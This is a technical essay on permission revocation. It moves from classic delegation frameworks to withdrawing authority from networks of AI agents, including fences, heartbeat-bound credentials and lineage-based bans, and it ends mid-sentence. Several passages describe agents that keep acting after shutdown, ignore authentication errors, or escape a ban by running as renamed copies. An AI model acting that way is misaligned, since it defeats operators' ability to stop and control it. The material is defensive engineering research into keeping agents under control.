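In the 2001 paper, no revocation was meant to leave anyone with more permissions than before. Access from Revocation makes an exception so that people B shut out can regain access when B loses the power to exclude them. Locality applies to all three permissions, so if O removes B's power locally, B's earlier prohibitions have to stay in force. The exception is therefore useful only for global revocations.

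The conditions for Timing Indifference depend on the type of revocation. For a revocation against D, they are:

| Revocation against D | Actions whose order relative to it may matter |
|---|---|
| Global, resilient | none |
| Global, non-resilient | actions that target D |
| Local, resilient | actions by D |
| Local, non-resilient | actions that target D and actions by D |

A non-resilient revocation cancels only grants D has already received, and a local revocation protects only grants D has already made. Two grants can always be reordered, but two revocations can be reordered only if the table allows it for both.

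### How the frameworks perform

Cramer and Casini report these results:

| Framework | Locality | Resilience Indifference | Access from Revocation | Timing Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, grants take precedence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2001, prohibitions take precedence | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2015 | yes | yes | yes | only for global revocations |
| 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

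When prohibitions take precedence, the 2001 framework fails Resilience Indifference because it does not let one prohibition disable another. Suppose O grants D the right and gives B the power to issue prohibitions, B prohibits D, and O then takes B's power away. If O does this by deletion, B's prohibition disappears and D regains access, but if O does it by prohibition, B's prohibition stays and D still has no access. Allowing prohibitions to disable each other would solve this.

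C's lost grant violates Timing Indifference, because A's revocation is global and D's grant targets C, not D. The case of the discredited revoker also violates it, although Cramer and Casini do not use the case this way. If O had taken away B's power first, B's deletion would have had no effect and D would have kept access.

The case of two revocations against D does not violate the requirement as printed. A's revocation is non-resilient and O's has the same target, so the requirement allows the order to matter. The case would violate the requirement if A used a strong global negative instead of a deletion. The order should then make no difference, but under the 2001 schemes E still keeps access only if O acts first.

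The 2015 framework fails at least one requirement on either reading of its definition of local revocation. Cramer and Casini describe a local revocation as issuing replacement grants to those who would otherwise be affected, so the order of revocations matters here too. Ambrossio, a co-author of the 2015 paper, instead gives a definition that copies every grant D has made, even an inactive one. If A has already removed D, and E with it, O's local revocation of D then gives E a new grant. E ends up with access in either order, but O's revocation has given access to someone who had none, which violates both Locality and Access from Revocation.

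### How the new framework meets them

Cramer and Casini built their framework in three stages. The first stage has only global revocations: the weak delete and two resilient prohibitions, one that overrides dependent grantors and one that overrides everyone. Grants and prohibitions only add arrows to the record, so their order does not matter. In the version with proofs, they note that order can matter only for a grant and a weak deletion between the same two principals, and that it should matter in that case.

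The system decides who has access by applying the good-chain rule to prohibitions that override dependent grantors. A prohibition that overrides everyone disables all grants to the target while its issuer has the necessary power.

The second stage adds non-resilient prohibitions, along with the shields that protect later grants from them. (The printed rule creates shields only against prohibitions that override everyone, but the definition of a shield covers both kinds, so this is probably a slip.)

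Shields record less than timestamps would, and the missing information can affect who has access. Suppose O bars D in Graph 2 with a non-resilient prohibition that overrides everyone. C then grants the right to D again, and the system shields that grant. If O repeats the revocation, the record does not change, because it already contains O's prohibition. The shield still protects C's grant, so D keeps access. A resilient revocation would have removed D's access, so the framework as printed violates Resilience Indifference. The proof assumes that no shield can exist against a prohibition that O has just issued, which is wrong when O repeats an old one. Removing the old shields whenever a revoker repeats a prohibition would fix this.

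The third stage adds local revocations. A replacement grant from O makes E independent of A, which is why the order of the two revocations matters. The new framework uses a bridge instead, which is an extra node that takes D's place in delegation chains but cannot act. If O makes a local revocation against D in Graph 1, the system:

1. copies D's grant to E, so that the bridge also leads to E;
2. copies A's grant to D, so that it also leads to the bridge;
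3. adds O's prohibition against D.

E's chain is now O, A, bridge, E. If A later deletes its grant to D, the copy that leads to the bridge must also be deleted. E then loses access, just as it would have if A had acted first. Under the printed rules, new grants and prohibitions against D also apply to its bridges, but the rules do not cover deletions.

The bridge also makes it easier to extend a local revocation. If O later learns that D chose E for a bad reason, a global revocation against D also blocks the bridge, and E loses access. With a replacement grant, O would have to withdraw E's grant separately. If B grants the right to D while D is barred, D gains nothing, but the grant reaches the bridge and gives E a second chain.

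The framework defines a separate bridge for every combination of revoker, target, permission, dominance and resilience. With 100 principals, three permissions and the five allowed pairs of dominance and resilience, there are 150,000 bridges. A real system would presumably create one only when a local revocation needed it.

The new framework can still be slow. It uses the good-chain rule, and Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues proved that deciding access under that rule is NP-complete, so the framework's access decisions are at least as hard.

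A framework can also meet all four requirements without being sensible. One that always gave everyone access, whatever anyone granted or revoked, would meet them all, because none of them requires a revocation to remove anything. A framework limited to grants and strong global negatives could meet them and still let in someone whom two supervisors had each rejected. Cramer and Casini say they did not try to capture every expectation. An obvious addition would be that a principal has no access immediately after someone who can override every grantor uses that power to revoke the principal's access.

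### Starting from the revoker's reasons

The 2015 paper by Cramer and colleagues set a more ambitious goal, which was to work out from people's reasons for granting and revoking exactly who should have access. Ambrossio gives four examples of such reasons:

| What happened | The revoker's attitude | Suitable revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaked information | distrusts the user and the user's earlier grants | strong global resilient |
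| The user is leaving for a rival company but never misused the right | distrusts the user but still trusts the earlier grants | strong local resilient |
| There is a rumour that the user took a bribe | suspects the user but would let others restore the right | strong global non-resilient |
| The revoker finds an old grant to a user they do not remember | neither trusts nor distrusts the user | weak global delete |

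A revoker with the power to override every grantor would also use it in the three cases that call for a strong revocation.

Trust Delegation Logic expresses these attitudes as formulas. If T_D means that D is trustworthy and K_A means that A strongly believes something, then K_A T_D means that A trusts D. The formula ¬K_A T_D means only that A lacks this trust, while K_A ¬T_D means that A distrusts D. A weaker kind of belief represents the rumour case, where A suspects D but accepts that the suspicion may be wrong.

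In the logic, a revoker has one of four attitudes to D: trust, no opinion, suspicion or distrust. The revoker also has one of these attitudes to the grants D has already made, which gives sixteen combinations. Six are impossible because a revoker cannot think worse of D's earlier grants than of D now. Each of the remaining ten corresponds to a grant or to one or more revocations. For example, a revoker who distrusts D but only suspects D's earlier grants needs both a local resilient revocation and a global non-resilient one.

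In the logic, a grant is a public announcement of trust, and a revocation is a public announcement of either distrust or the end of trust. A principal has access exactly when the owner, O, trusts it, either directly or through other people's judgments. If O gives a principal A the right to delegate, O adopts A's trust in others but not A's distrust. If O also gives A the power to override everyone, O adopts A's distrust as well.

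The main theorem is that a principal has access in the delegation graph if and only if these announcements imply that the owner trusts that principal. The theorem covers all permitted sequences of actions except those in which powers to override everyone cancel each other in a circle. Ambrossio sketches the proof. Unlike the four simple requirements, this condition determines the outcome in every case it covers, so it would rule out a framework that always gave everyone access.

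Cramer and Casini object that the logic is complex and depends on many design choices, so it is hard to tell whether it captures what people mean by a revocation. Ambrossio describes one such choice. Suppose the owner, O, gives A the power to override everyone, A passes it to B, and B uses it against C, to whom A has granted access. If O takes A's power away, B loses it too, and C should regain access. Ambrossio rejects a simpler version of the logic in which A would still accept B's distrust of C, leaving C without access. In the final version, B announces that the owner should distrust C, which gives the intended result. The logic was therefore partly designed to match outcomes its authors already wanted, which weakens the theorem as evidence that those outcomes are right.

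The two approaches conflict on local revocation. In the logic, when O makes a local revocation against D, O also announces that it trusts D's earlier grants. If A has already removed D and E, this announcement gives O a reason to trust E, so E should regain access. Ambrossio's definition does restore E's access. This result is correct under the theorem, but Locality and Access from Revocation both forbid it.

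The simple requirements seem the better guide here. An owner who bars D probably doesn't expect this to restore access for someone A has shut out. The owner can always grant E the right directly. Cramer and Casini suggest revising the logic so that it also satisfies the simple requirements, but leave this to future work.

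## Withdrawing one delegation in a workflow of shared AI agents

Most of the schemes so far rely on a single system that holds the whole record of grants. AI agents that work together may belong to different organizations, and each organization has to know who loses authority when someone withdraws a delegation. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang propose a signed record that lets an organization work this out itself, and a rule for deciding which agents should stop.

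### The record and the rule

The record is a delegation graph for one permission. Each agent's deployer is the organization that runs it. When a parent agent delegates to a child, the parent's deployer signs a new arrow from parent to child, and the child's deployer signs an updated list of the delegations the child has accepted. The delegation counts only once both have signed. To withdraw it, the parent's deployer signs a notice naming the arrow and adds the notice to a log. The log has regular checkpoints that each depend on every entry before them, so anyone who has seen a checkpoint can detect whether those entries are later removed or changed.

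The graph starts from one or more roots, which all the organizations trust from the outset. Write reach(G) for the roots and all the agents that a chain of arrows connects to a root in graph G. If someone withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should stop are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "without". These are the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. An agent belongs to this set exactly when every chain from a root to that agent uses e, because a single chain that avoids e keeps the agent reachable.

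Suppose a human authorizes a planner and a reviewer, which both authorize the same worker. The worker authorizes a tool agent, and the planner also authorizes a search agent. If the human withdraws the grant to the planner, only the planner and the search agent should stop, because the worker and the tool agent are still reachable through the reviewer. A cascade down every branch below the planner would also stop the worker and the tool agent.

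| Withdrawn delegation | Agents that should stop | Agents that a full cascade stops |
|---|---|---|
| human → planner | planner, search agent | planner, search agent, worker, tool agent |
| human → reviewer | reviewer | reviewer, worker, tool agent |
| planner → worker | none | worker, tool agent |
| reviewer → worker | none | worker, tool agent |
| worker → tool agent | tool agent | tool agent |
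| planner → search agent | search agent | search agent |

### The same result as weak global delete

*VERA* cites the 2001 classification but does not say where its own rule belongs in it. The rule stops the same agents as a weak global delete. As Cramer and colleagues define that scheme, the only other grants it deletes are those of principals who have lost the right to delegate, so it leaves every remaining chain from the source of authority intact. The principals who keep access are therefore those who are reachable without the withdrawn grant. (This assumes that every recipient may delegate further, as *VERA*'s model does.)

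When the human withdraws the planner's grant, a weak global delete also erases the planner's grant to the search agent. In *VERA*, that second grant stays in the graph but has no effect, and it would take effect again if the reviewer later authorized the planner.

An agent can also keep its authority through a chain that includes the revoker, as with the weak deletions in Graph 2. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describes the rule as keeping a shared agent while an independent path remains. But the path only has to be independent of the withdrawn delegation, not of the revoker.

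Only the parent's deployer can sign a withdrawal, so revocation is grant-dependent at the level of organizations. If another company runs the planner, the human's organization cannot withdraw the planner's grant to the worker. It can only withdraw the planner's own authority, which stops the search agent too.

### Stopping too many agents or too few

*VERA* measures a revocation method by counting two kinds of error. Over-revocation is the number of agents that the method stopped but should not have, and under-revocation is the number that it should have stopped but did not. Stopping an agent wrongly interrupts legitimate work, while failing to stop one leaves it with authority it should no longer have.

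A full cascade is correct if every agent has only one parent, as some proposals for agent identity assume. With shared agents, it over-revokes. In this workflow, it revokes two agents too many when the human withdraws the planner's grant. Under-revocation is likely when each organization revokes only its own agents. Suppose another company runs the search agent and the human's organization runs the rest. A cascade limited to the human's organization would stop the planner, the worker and the tool agent but miss the search agent, so it would over-revoke by two and under-revoke by one.

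Several withdrawals at once can cause under-revocation even if the system handles each one correctly. If the planner and the reviewer both withdraw their grants to the worker, the worker and the tool agent should stop. But each withdrawal alone stops no agent, so a system that computes the two results separately and combines them doesn't stop any either. The security hole with two supervisors had a similar cause, since each supervisor's objection seemed to leave a valid route through the other. The agents that should stop after a set R of withdrawals are reach(G) \ reach(G \ R). The system can also handle the withdrawals one at a time, provided it updates the graph after each.

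Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the faulty method on 200 random graphs of 80 agents, with 39,991 sets of two to four delegations to the same agent. It missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. Random graphs are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, but an operator who suspects that an agent is compromised might well withdraw all its grants together.

### Checking a withdrawal without the whole graph

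An organization may not want to show its partners every delegation it has made. *VERA* therefore lets it send a proof with less information. After the human withdraws the planner's grant, the proof contains:

- for each agent that keeps its authority, one signed chain from a root with no withdrawn delegation in it;
- for each agent that stops, its deployer's signed list of every delegation the agent had accepted;
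- a signed list of all the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal.

The recipient checks that every agent on the last list appears in exactly one of the two groups. It also checks that any delegation a stopped agent still holds comes from another stopped agent. Here the planner's only grant has been withdrawn, and the search agent's only grant comes from the planner. No chain can lead from a root to either of them, because it would have to enter the stopped group from outside.

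Without the lists of accepted delegations, a dishonest sender could withdraw the planner's grant to the worker, leave the reviewer's grant out of the proof and make the worker appear to have lost its authority. In one test, the prototype rejected all 40 such attempts.

However, the proof is correct only for the withdrawals the recipient has received. If a notice is late, the recipient will continue to accept an agent that should have stopped. *VERA* leaves delivering notices to another part of the system and does not protect against a deployer that signs contradictory statements.

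### What the tests measured

Liu, Yu and Jiang ran their main test in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran seven kinds of workflow and 18 variants of a customer-support workflow, each 20 times, and converted the recorded calls between agents into 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 cases, at least one agent had several parents. In eight, agents from different organizations shared an agent.

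*VERA* replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. A full cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them, and a cascade limited to one organization did so in 49.0%. The limited cascade missed agents in all 880 withdrawals whose effects should have crossed into another organization. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent had another parent that could keep it authorized. *VERA*'s rule kept the agent authorized every time. A full cascade never did, and neither did a method that removes all of an agent's authority whenever it loses one grant.

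The rule's perfect score shows that the software computes the rule correctly, but not that the rule is the right one, because the researchers used it to define the correct answer. The 20 runs of each case were deterministic, so the 320 withdrawals amount to only 16 different ones. The paper therefore treats the 25 cases as its sample when it estimates how often the other methods fail. In an average case, a full cascade stopped too many agents for 46.9% of the delegations (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 64.8%).

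The researchers chose these workflows themselves, so they also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. They extracted 47 graphs, of which 31 contained a point with several parents. Only 18 graphs were suitable for the test, because most had loops, which the rule cannot handle until someone separates the repetitions. In those 18, a full cascade gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the arrows. But the arrows show that one step of a program can follow another, not that one agent authorized another. The result suggests that shared agents are common in such software, but it does not show how often a withdrawal would affect one.

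Speed does not seem to be an obstacle. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the prototype identified which agents to stop in about two milliseconds. Checking a proof took just under half a second, mostly because the prototype had to verify many signatures. An organization does this work when it receives a withdrawal, not each time an agent acts. The proof improves privacy only modestly, since it is still about two thirds the size of the full signed record.

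### One valid path or everyone's consent

The rule assumes that any one parent can authorize the worker on its own. This makes sense if the planner and the reviewer use the worker for separate jobs, but less sense if the reviewer is there to check the planner's requests. In that case, if the human withdraws the reviewer's grant, only the reviewer stops, and the worker carries out the planner's requests without review.

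*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, distinguishes "any-of" authority, where one qualified principal is enough, from "all-of" authority, where every relevant principal must consent. Any-of would suit an emergency in which any senior clinician may approve an exception, and all-of a purchase that needs the requester, the manager and the finance department to agree. The framework uses all-of by default and requires designers to declare any-of explicitly, because an agent could otherwise act with incomplete authority.

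If the worker needs the consent of both its parents and the human withdraws the planner's grant, the planner, the search agent, the worker and the tool agent should all stop. A full cascade stops exactly these agents. In general, if every agent needs the consent of all its parents, losing any one parent stops the agent and everything below it, so a cascade is correct and no longer over-revokes. It is then also correct to work out several withdrawals separately and combine the results.

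If the worker needs consent from every authorizer, each additional authorizer can stop it, so a second grant makes its authority easier to lose. The system must also keep a record of whose consent is required. If it simply erased the planner's grant to the worker, the reviewer would be the only authorizer left, and the worker could continue with the reviewer's consent alone.

*VERA* states its assumption and says that other policies need different rules. But its record shows who called whom and for which action, with no specific field for whether one caller's approval was enough. An organization that recorded its workflows this way could not later tell a shared worker that needed only one approval from a worker that needed two. Where the worker can spend money or change records, letting it continue without a required approval seems worse to me than interrupting it needlessly, so *SARC*'s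 default is safer there. For a worker that only looks up public information, requiring everyone's consent would cause interruptions for little benefit.

Zhu and Wang represent both policies in the same format. For each piece of work, the system stores the smallest sets of roots whose authority is enough to permit it. Suppose company X authorizes the planner and company Y authorizes the reviewer. If either company's authority is enough, the sets are {X} and {Y}. If both must consent, the only set is {X, Y}. With a third company, Z, a rule that any two must agree gives {X, Y}, {X, Z} and {Y, Z}. When X withdraws, the system discards every set that contains X, and the work may continue only if a set remains.

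The system also records which set the worker is using. If the worker was acting under {X}, it needs a new authorization decision before it can continue the same operation under {Y}. This addresses a gap in the reachability rule, which lets the worker keep its authority but doesn't specify whether it may finish a job it began for X. Work that has already reached an outside service raises further problems. However, the sets contain only roots. In the original example, the planner and the reviewer have the same human as their root, so the sets could not show whether one or both must approve.

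### How much history a later withdrawal needs

The effect of a later withdrawal depends on which grants exist, not just on which agents have access now. Suppose the human had also authorized the search agent directly. The search agent already had access through the planner, so the extra grant would not at first change which agents have access, or which agents can reach which others through chains of delegation. But if the human later withdrew the grant to the planner, the search agent would keep its access only because of the extra grant.

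Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, worked out how much a system has to record about its history. They treat two histories as equivalent if each possible sequence of later grants, withdrawals and uses is valid after both or after neither. A system only has to record enough to tell apart histories that are not equivalent.

To show how much a map of who can reach whom leaves out, they arrange N agents in a chain below the root, in which each authorizes the next. Any principal in the chain may also authorize agents beyond the next one. These N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts never change who can reach whom, but each can matter later, because it could be the only grant left to an agent after the others are withdrawn. Five agents allow ten shortcuts, so 1,024 different records produce the same map.

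If nobody can withdraw a grant, the system needs only one bit per agent for each right, to show whether the agent has it. With withdrawals, N agents need about N² bits, one for each possible grant, so 100 agents need 10,000 bits instead of 100. Deleting unsupported grants, as a weak global delete does, saves almost nothing in the worst case. Allowing each agent only one grantor reduces the requirement to about 660 bits, but the worker could then keep only the planner or the reviewer as its grantor, and losing that grantor would stop the worker.

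Even 10,000 bits is little more than a kilobyte, so storage is hardly a problem for an ordinary database. But the system may discard the wrong information. A proof in *VERA*, for example, includes only one chain for each surviving agent. If the worker's chain runs through the reviewer and the human later withdraws the reviewer's grant, a recipient with only that proof needs a new one to tell whether the worker still has authority through the planner. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that a valid chain establishes present access but not what will survive later changes.

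The risk is greater for an AI agent that keeps a summary of its history. Suppose the summary retains at most b bits about m possible shortcuts, each equally likely to be present or absent. When asked about a shortcut chosen at random, the agent answers wrongly with probability at least h⁻¹(1 − b/m), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) and the inverse is the value between 0 and ½. If the summary retains half the information (b = m/2), the agent is wrong at least 11% of the time. More reasoning cannot lower this minimum unless the agent can look at the history again.

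Choi and colleagues also tested language models on pairs of cases with the same current access, later withdrawal and question, but opposite correct answers. GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history. With a summary of at most 256 tokens, it got none of the pairs right. This was inevitable because the two summaries in each pair were identical, so the result reflects what the summaries lacked and does not measure how well the model reasons.

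In a harder test, two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, had to maintain their own memory as grants and withdrawals arrived. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record. The exact record would always have fitted within the memory limit, so lack of space does not explain the difference. Gemma also gave wrong answers from some memories that contained enough information for the test. The cases were artificial and only a few models were tested, and stronger models might do better.

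A separate program can hold the record and check each action before it takes effect. In two runs of 128 cases each, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions per run. All eight went ahead when the check was only advisory, and none did when the program could block them. The program still needs the full record of grants, and in some workflows it must also record how much of a shared limit the agents have already used. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each could buy an item without exceeding its own limit, and the delegation graph would not change after the first purchase, so the program could not use the graph alone to prevent the second.

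## Actions already under way and agents that are replaced or copied

The classification determines who holds authority after a revocation. It does not cover what happens to an action that someone started while the authority was valid, and it assumes that a principal stays the same principal. Both gaps matter more with AI agents, because agents hand work to outside services, and because people or the agents themselves can replace and copy them.

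In the earlier example, the worker serves company X through the planner and company Y through the reviewer. Suppose the planner has asked it to buy equipment for X. The worker has reserved the money with a payment provider and left a message with a separate queue service, which will complete the purchase overnight. X then cancels the task and gets an acknowledgement, revokes the credential that the worker used for X, and sees the planner's process end. The queue service still delivers its message that night, and the payment goes through.

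Zhu and Wang start from a case in which cancelling a task and revoking a credential may not stop work already under way. Under MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, cancelling a task is only a request, and the reply doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Revoking the credential prevents the worker from using it again, but a queue service that has already accepted the message may never check it.

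### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang want a system to be able to prove that one root, such as X, can no longer cause any new action, even if others, such as Y, still can. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. It holds for X when:

- every provider has put up a fence, after which it refuses any action that relies on X's old grant;
- a receipt accounts for each action under that grant that was still open at the withdrawal or that a provider accepted between the withdrawal and its fence, and none of these can lead to a further action;
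- every task, credential, reservation or timer that relied on the grant has ended, can no longer cause an action, or has moved to other authority;
- every message that one provider handed to another under the grant has a known outcome.

The withdrawal begins with a cut in X's own ledger. Everything that relies on X's grant records the grant's version number, called an epoch. If the grant is at epoch 7, the cut retires that epoch, and from then on nobody can issue or pass on authority under it. The ledger also fixes the list of providers and messages that the system must account for. The payment provider has not yet received notice of the cut, so it would still accept the payment.

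The system then finds everything that relies on epoch 7: the purchase task, the reservation and the queued message. The worker's jobs for Y can continue because they record Y's grant. If the worker switches the purchase to Y's authority, the operation and its permitted effects must stay the same, so the worker cannot use the switch to make a larger purchase. Tasks that the worker has passed on don't switch automatically.

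Next, each provider puts up its fence and records it in the same ordered log as the requests it accepts. If the message reaches the payment provider before the fence, the provider accepts the payment, even though X has already made the cut. It issues a receipt once the fence is up. If the message arrives after the fence, the provider refuses it. The companies don't have to compare clocks, because only the order within each provider's log matters.

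A message between two providers needs separate treatment because both can miss it while it is in transit. The queue service could report that it has nothing left to send just after sending the message, and the payment provider could report that it has received nothing just before the message arrives. Both reports would be true, but the payment could still go through. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier and require that it have exactly one recorded outcome: acceptance, refusal at a fence, or expiry. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received would not be enough, since a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

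Finally, each provider signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence, and a timeout never counts as success. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still open, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory.

After a "quiescent" verdict, the worker may still be running for Y. X's money may also leave its account the next day, because a payment that the provider accepted before the fence may still settle, and a refund needs its own authorization. If X later authorizes the work again, the new grant has a new epoch, so nothing left over from epoch 7 becomes valid again. In the police system, by contrast, an old delegation could become valid again under lazy enforcement because the record identified a membership only by name and role.

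### Why a cascade can stop too much and too little

A cascade from the planner would stop the worker and the jobs that Y still authorizes. But the payment would go through, because the queue service only holds a message and was never granted a right, so it is not below the planner in the delegation graph. Zhu and Wang conclude that a cascade can remove too much authority and still miss an effect that has already moved outside the delegation tree. *VERA*'s rule for shared agents would keep the worker running but would not stop the message.

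The argument assumes that the payment provider doesn't check X's authority again when it completes the reservation. If it did, and had received notice of the withdrawal, it would refuse the payment without any further protocol. A fence in effect makes every provider perform this late check, and the receipts show which actions went through before the fence.

Some providers may offer neither a fence nor a full list of outstanding work. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can then be both safe and complete. From outside, a provider with nothing left to do for X can look identical to one holding a delayed job that will make a payment. A verifier that declares the first quiescent will wrongly declare the second quiescent too, so it is unsafe. A verifier that declares neither quiescent is incomplete, because it misses the case in which all work has stopped. The protocol therefore returns "indeterminate"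 for X, and with such a provider that result may never change.

### Seventeen staged shutdowns

The evaluation has 17 test cases, which run on one machine with simulated providers and harmless actions. In the central comparison, a separate worker process schedules an action. The test program then cancels the task, waits for the acknowledgement, and lets the worker attempt the action anyway. The runs differ in what else the test program does after the worker schedules the action.

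| Control | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | refused in both |

The fence held in two further cases, one that restarted the ledger and one that used a process that had opened it before the cut. In another case, the work moved from root A to root B and continued. The system correctly accounted for one action from before the cut and one from between the cut and the fence. It returned "indeterminate" in two cases, one with a missing fence and one with an uncooperative provider. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand.

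A separately written checker agreed on all 17 records. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified and then given matching checksums, so it checked the records' content and not just their checksums.

The comparison isolates the effect of the fence well because nothing else changed. But it includes only a few runs, and the researchers did not run a cascade. Their case against cascades rests on the example and the definitions. The tests also do not show whether real payment and queue services would provide the necessary fences and receipts, or how long a shutdown across several companies would take.

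### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

A provider that has lost its connection to X cannot receive notice of the cut, so it accepts the old authority until its fence is up. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that lapse without any message reaching the provider. Its motivating example is a coding assistant that has launched 50 sub-agents, each with an access token valid for an hour. If the operator shuts the assistant down because it has begun to write insecure code, the sub-agents can keep publishing that code until their tokens expire.

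Agents usually send heartbeats to a server. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), for example, the server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a heartbeat, but this changes only a status label and revokes no rights. In Deochake's scheme, a parent sends heartbeats to its children, and these carry authority. Once per fixed interval, the parent signs that interval's number with a key used only for heartbeats. To get access to a service, a child must present a recent heartbeat and its own signature. Any service can be the verifier, and it needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. If the parent stops signing, its children soon lose access because they have no recent heartbeat to present.

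The paper's assumptions give an upper limit on how long an orphaned child can go on acting. Let Δ be the interval between heartbeats, W the maximum age of an acceptable heartbeat, and ε the most by which the verifier's clock may be wrong. If the parent stops at time t, its last heartbeat has the number n = ⌊t/Δ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. A verifier whose clock reads v accepts that heartbeat only while

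⌊v/Δ⌋ − n ≤ W/Δ.

If W is a multiple of Δ, this is the same as v < nΔ + W + Δ. Since nΔ is at most t, acceptance ends before t + W + Δ on the verifier's clock. If that clock is slow, it ends up to ε later, so the child can act for at most

W + Δ + ε.

Deochake uses an interval of 10 seconds, a maximum age of 30 seconds and a clock error of 1 second, which add up to a maximum of 41 seconds. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at second 100 and stops just afterwards. The verifier accepts that heartbeat until its clock reads 140, so the child keeps its authority for 40 seconds, or 41 if the clock is one second slow. If the parent stops at second 109 instead, the child keeps its authority for only 31 seconds on an accurate clock.

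Several things can lengthen this time:

- A parent may hand out heartbeats in advance, so that its children survive a network failure. Three extra heartbeats add 30 seconds, for a total of 71.
- A verifier may allow a grace period, and each interval of grace adds 10 seconds.
- The operator may need time to notice that something is wrong. If that takes five minutes, the 41 seconds are a small part of the total.

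Letting unwanted access last longer can be acceptable because lost heartbeats also stop legitimate agents. With the 10-second interval, a healthy group of agents freezes after about 40 seconds without deliveries. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%. That is a small improvement, and it allows 30 more seconds of unwanted access, but it may be worthwhile where connections often fail for longer.

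The damage an agent can do before revocation takes effect depends on how fast it acts as well as how long the delay lasts. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second revocation window lets a fast agent make about 6,000 unauthorized calls. At the same rate, 41 seconds would allow about 4,100.

### Grandchildren, siblings and a dangerous farewell

Deochake's printed verification procedure checks only the direct parent's heartbeat. Suppose a root agent launched the planner, which then launched the worker. If the root agent stops, the planner loses access but keeps its signing key, so it could continue sending heartbeats to the worker. Elsewhere, Deochake writes that the number of signatures to check grows with the tree's depth, which implies that the verifier checks every level. In that case, all the agents below the root lose access within the same 41 seconds.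 If instead each agent only stopped signing once its own access lapsed, the delays would add up, and the worker could continue for 82 seconds.

In a tree of 49 agents on four levels, killing the root agent ended access for the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the test's limit of 20 seconds. Agents at the bottom did not keep access longer than those at the top. These results are consistent with a check of every level.

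To remove one child and keep its siblings, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that child. This does not reliably exclude the child, because all the children receive the same heartbeat. A sibling could pass it on, and the excluded child could use it with its own credential. One proposed way of distributing heartbeats has agents forward them to each other. Including the child's identifier in each heartbeat would prevent an excluded child from using a sibling's, but the parent would then have to sign a separate heartbeat for each child.

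The parent can also tell its children to shut down by sending a special heartbeat with the highest possible number. The printed procedure rejects heartbeats that are too old but not ones from the future. If the parent signed this heartbeat like any other, a child that ignored the instruction could keep presenting it and never lose access. The tested software does reject future heartbeats, so the omission is probably a mistake in the printed version.

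In a test with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, five workers kept calling tools after their parent had stopped running. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 45 seconds, and nothing would have stopped them for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. Another worker was told to ignore all authentication errors and kept trying, but all ten of its attempts failed. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the agent stopping on its own.

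An attacker who steals a parent's signing key can keep producing heartbeats, so verifiers then need a message telling them to stop trusting the key. Heartbeats also cannot stop X's overnight payment if the payment provider checks the worker's credential only when it accepts the reservation. Zhu and Wang therefore treat an expired credential as evidence only about that credential.

### A ban on a name

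A prohibition applies to a named principal, but the same agent can run again under another name. Suppose D in Graph 2 has leaked data, and A uses a strong global negative so that C cannot restore D's access. A copy of D with the same code and memory then starts running as D2, and C grants it the right. A's prohibition is against D, so it doesn't affect this grant. The software that leaked the data has access again through the chain O, A, C, D2. C may not have intended to defy A, since a management program could have started the copy automatically.

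Banning D's exact code instead of its name would stop D2, but only until someone changed a line of that code. It would also ban other agents with the same code, even if the fault came from something stored in D's memory.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, attach the ban to descent. They treat each version or copy of an agent as a new generation. A ledger outside the agents' control registers every generation with a fresh number, a digest of its code and settings, and a single parent. Each generation g has a marker of its own, m(g), and also carries the markers of all its ancestors:

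M(g) = M(parent of g) ∪ {m(g)}.

Revoking a generation adds its marker to a permanent set of banned markers. A generation g may act only if M(g), the set of markers it carries, contains no banned marker. If the ledger lists D2 as a copy of D, then D2 carries D's marker and is banned whatever name it uses. If a copy was offline when D was revoked, its next request is refused. The ban resembles a global, resilient revocation that overrides every grantor, except that it spreads through copies instead of grants.

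Zhu and Wang assume that the ledger records every agent's parent and that every action needing protection passes through a program that checks the ledger. If someone installs D's code at another company as a new agent, the ledger won't show a connection with D. Zhu and Wang don't try to recognize related agents by their code or behaviour.

### Sharing out what is left

Copying an agent can multiply its authority even if no authority is revoked. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend 100 units. It makes two copies, and each passes a check that its limit is no higher than the original's, but together the two copies can spend 200.

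In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, a copy's grant may be "no wider than the source's". That rule limits each copy but does not by itself divide a budget between them. Zhu and Wang instead require the copies to share what the original has left. If it has already spent 25 units, two copies could receive 45 and 30. For each root, the ledger enforces

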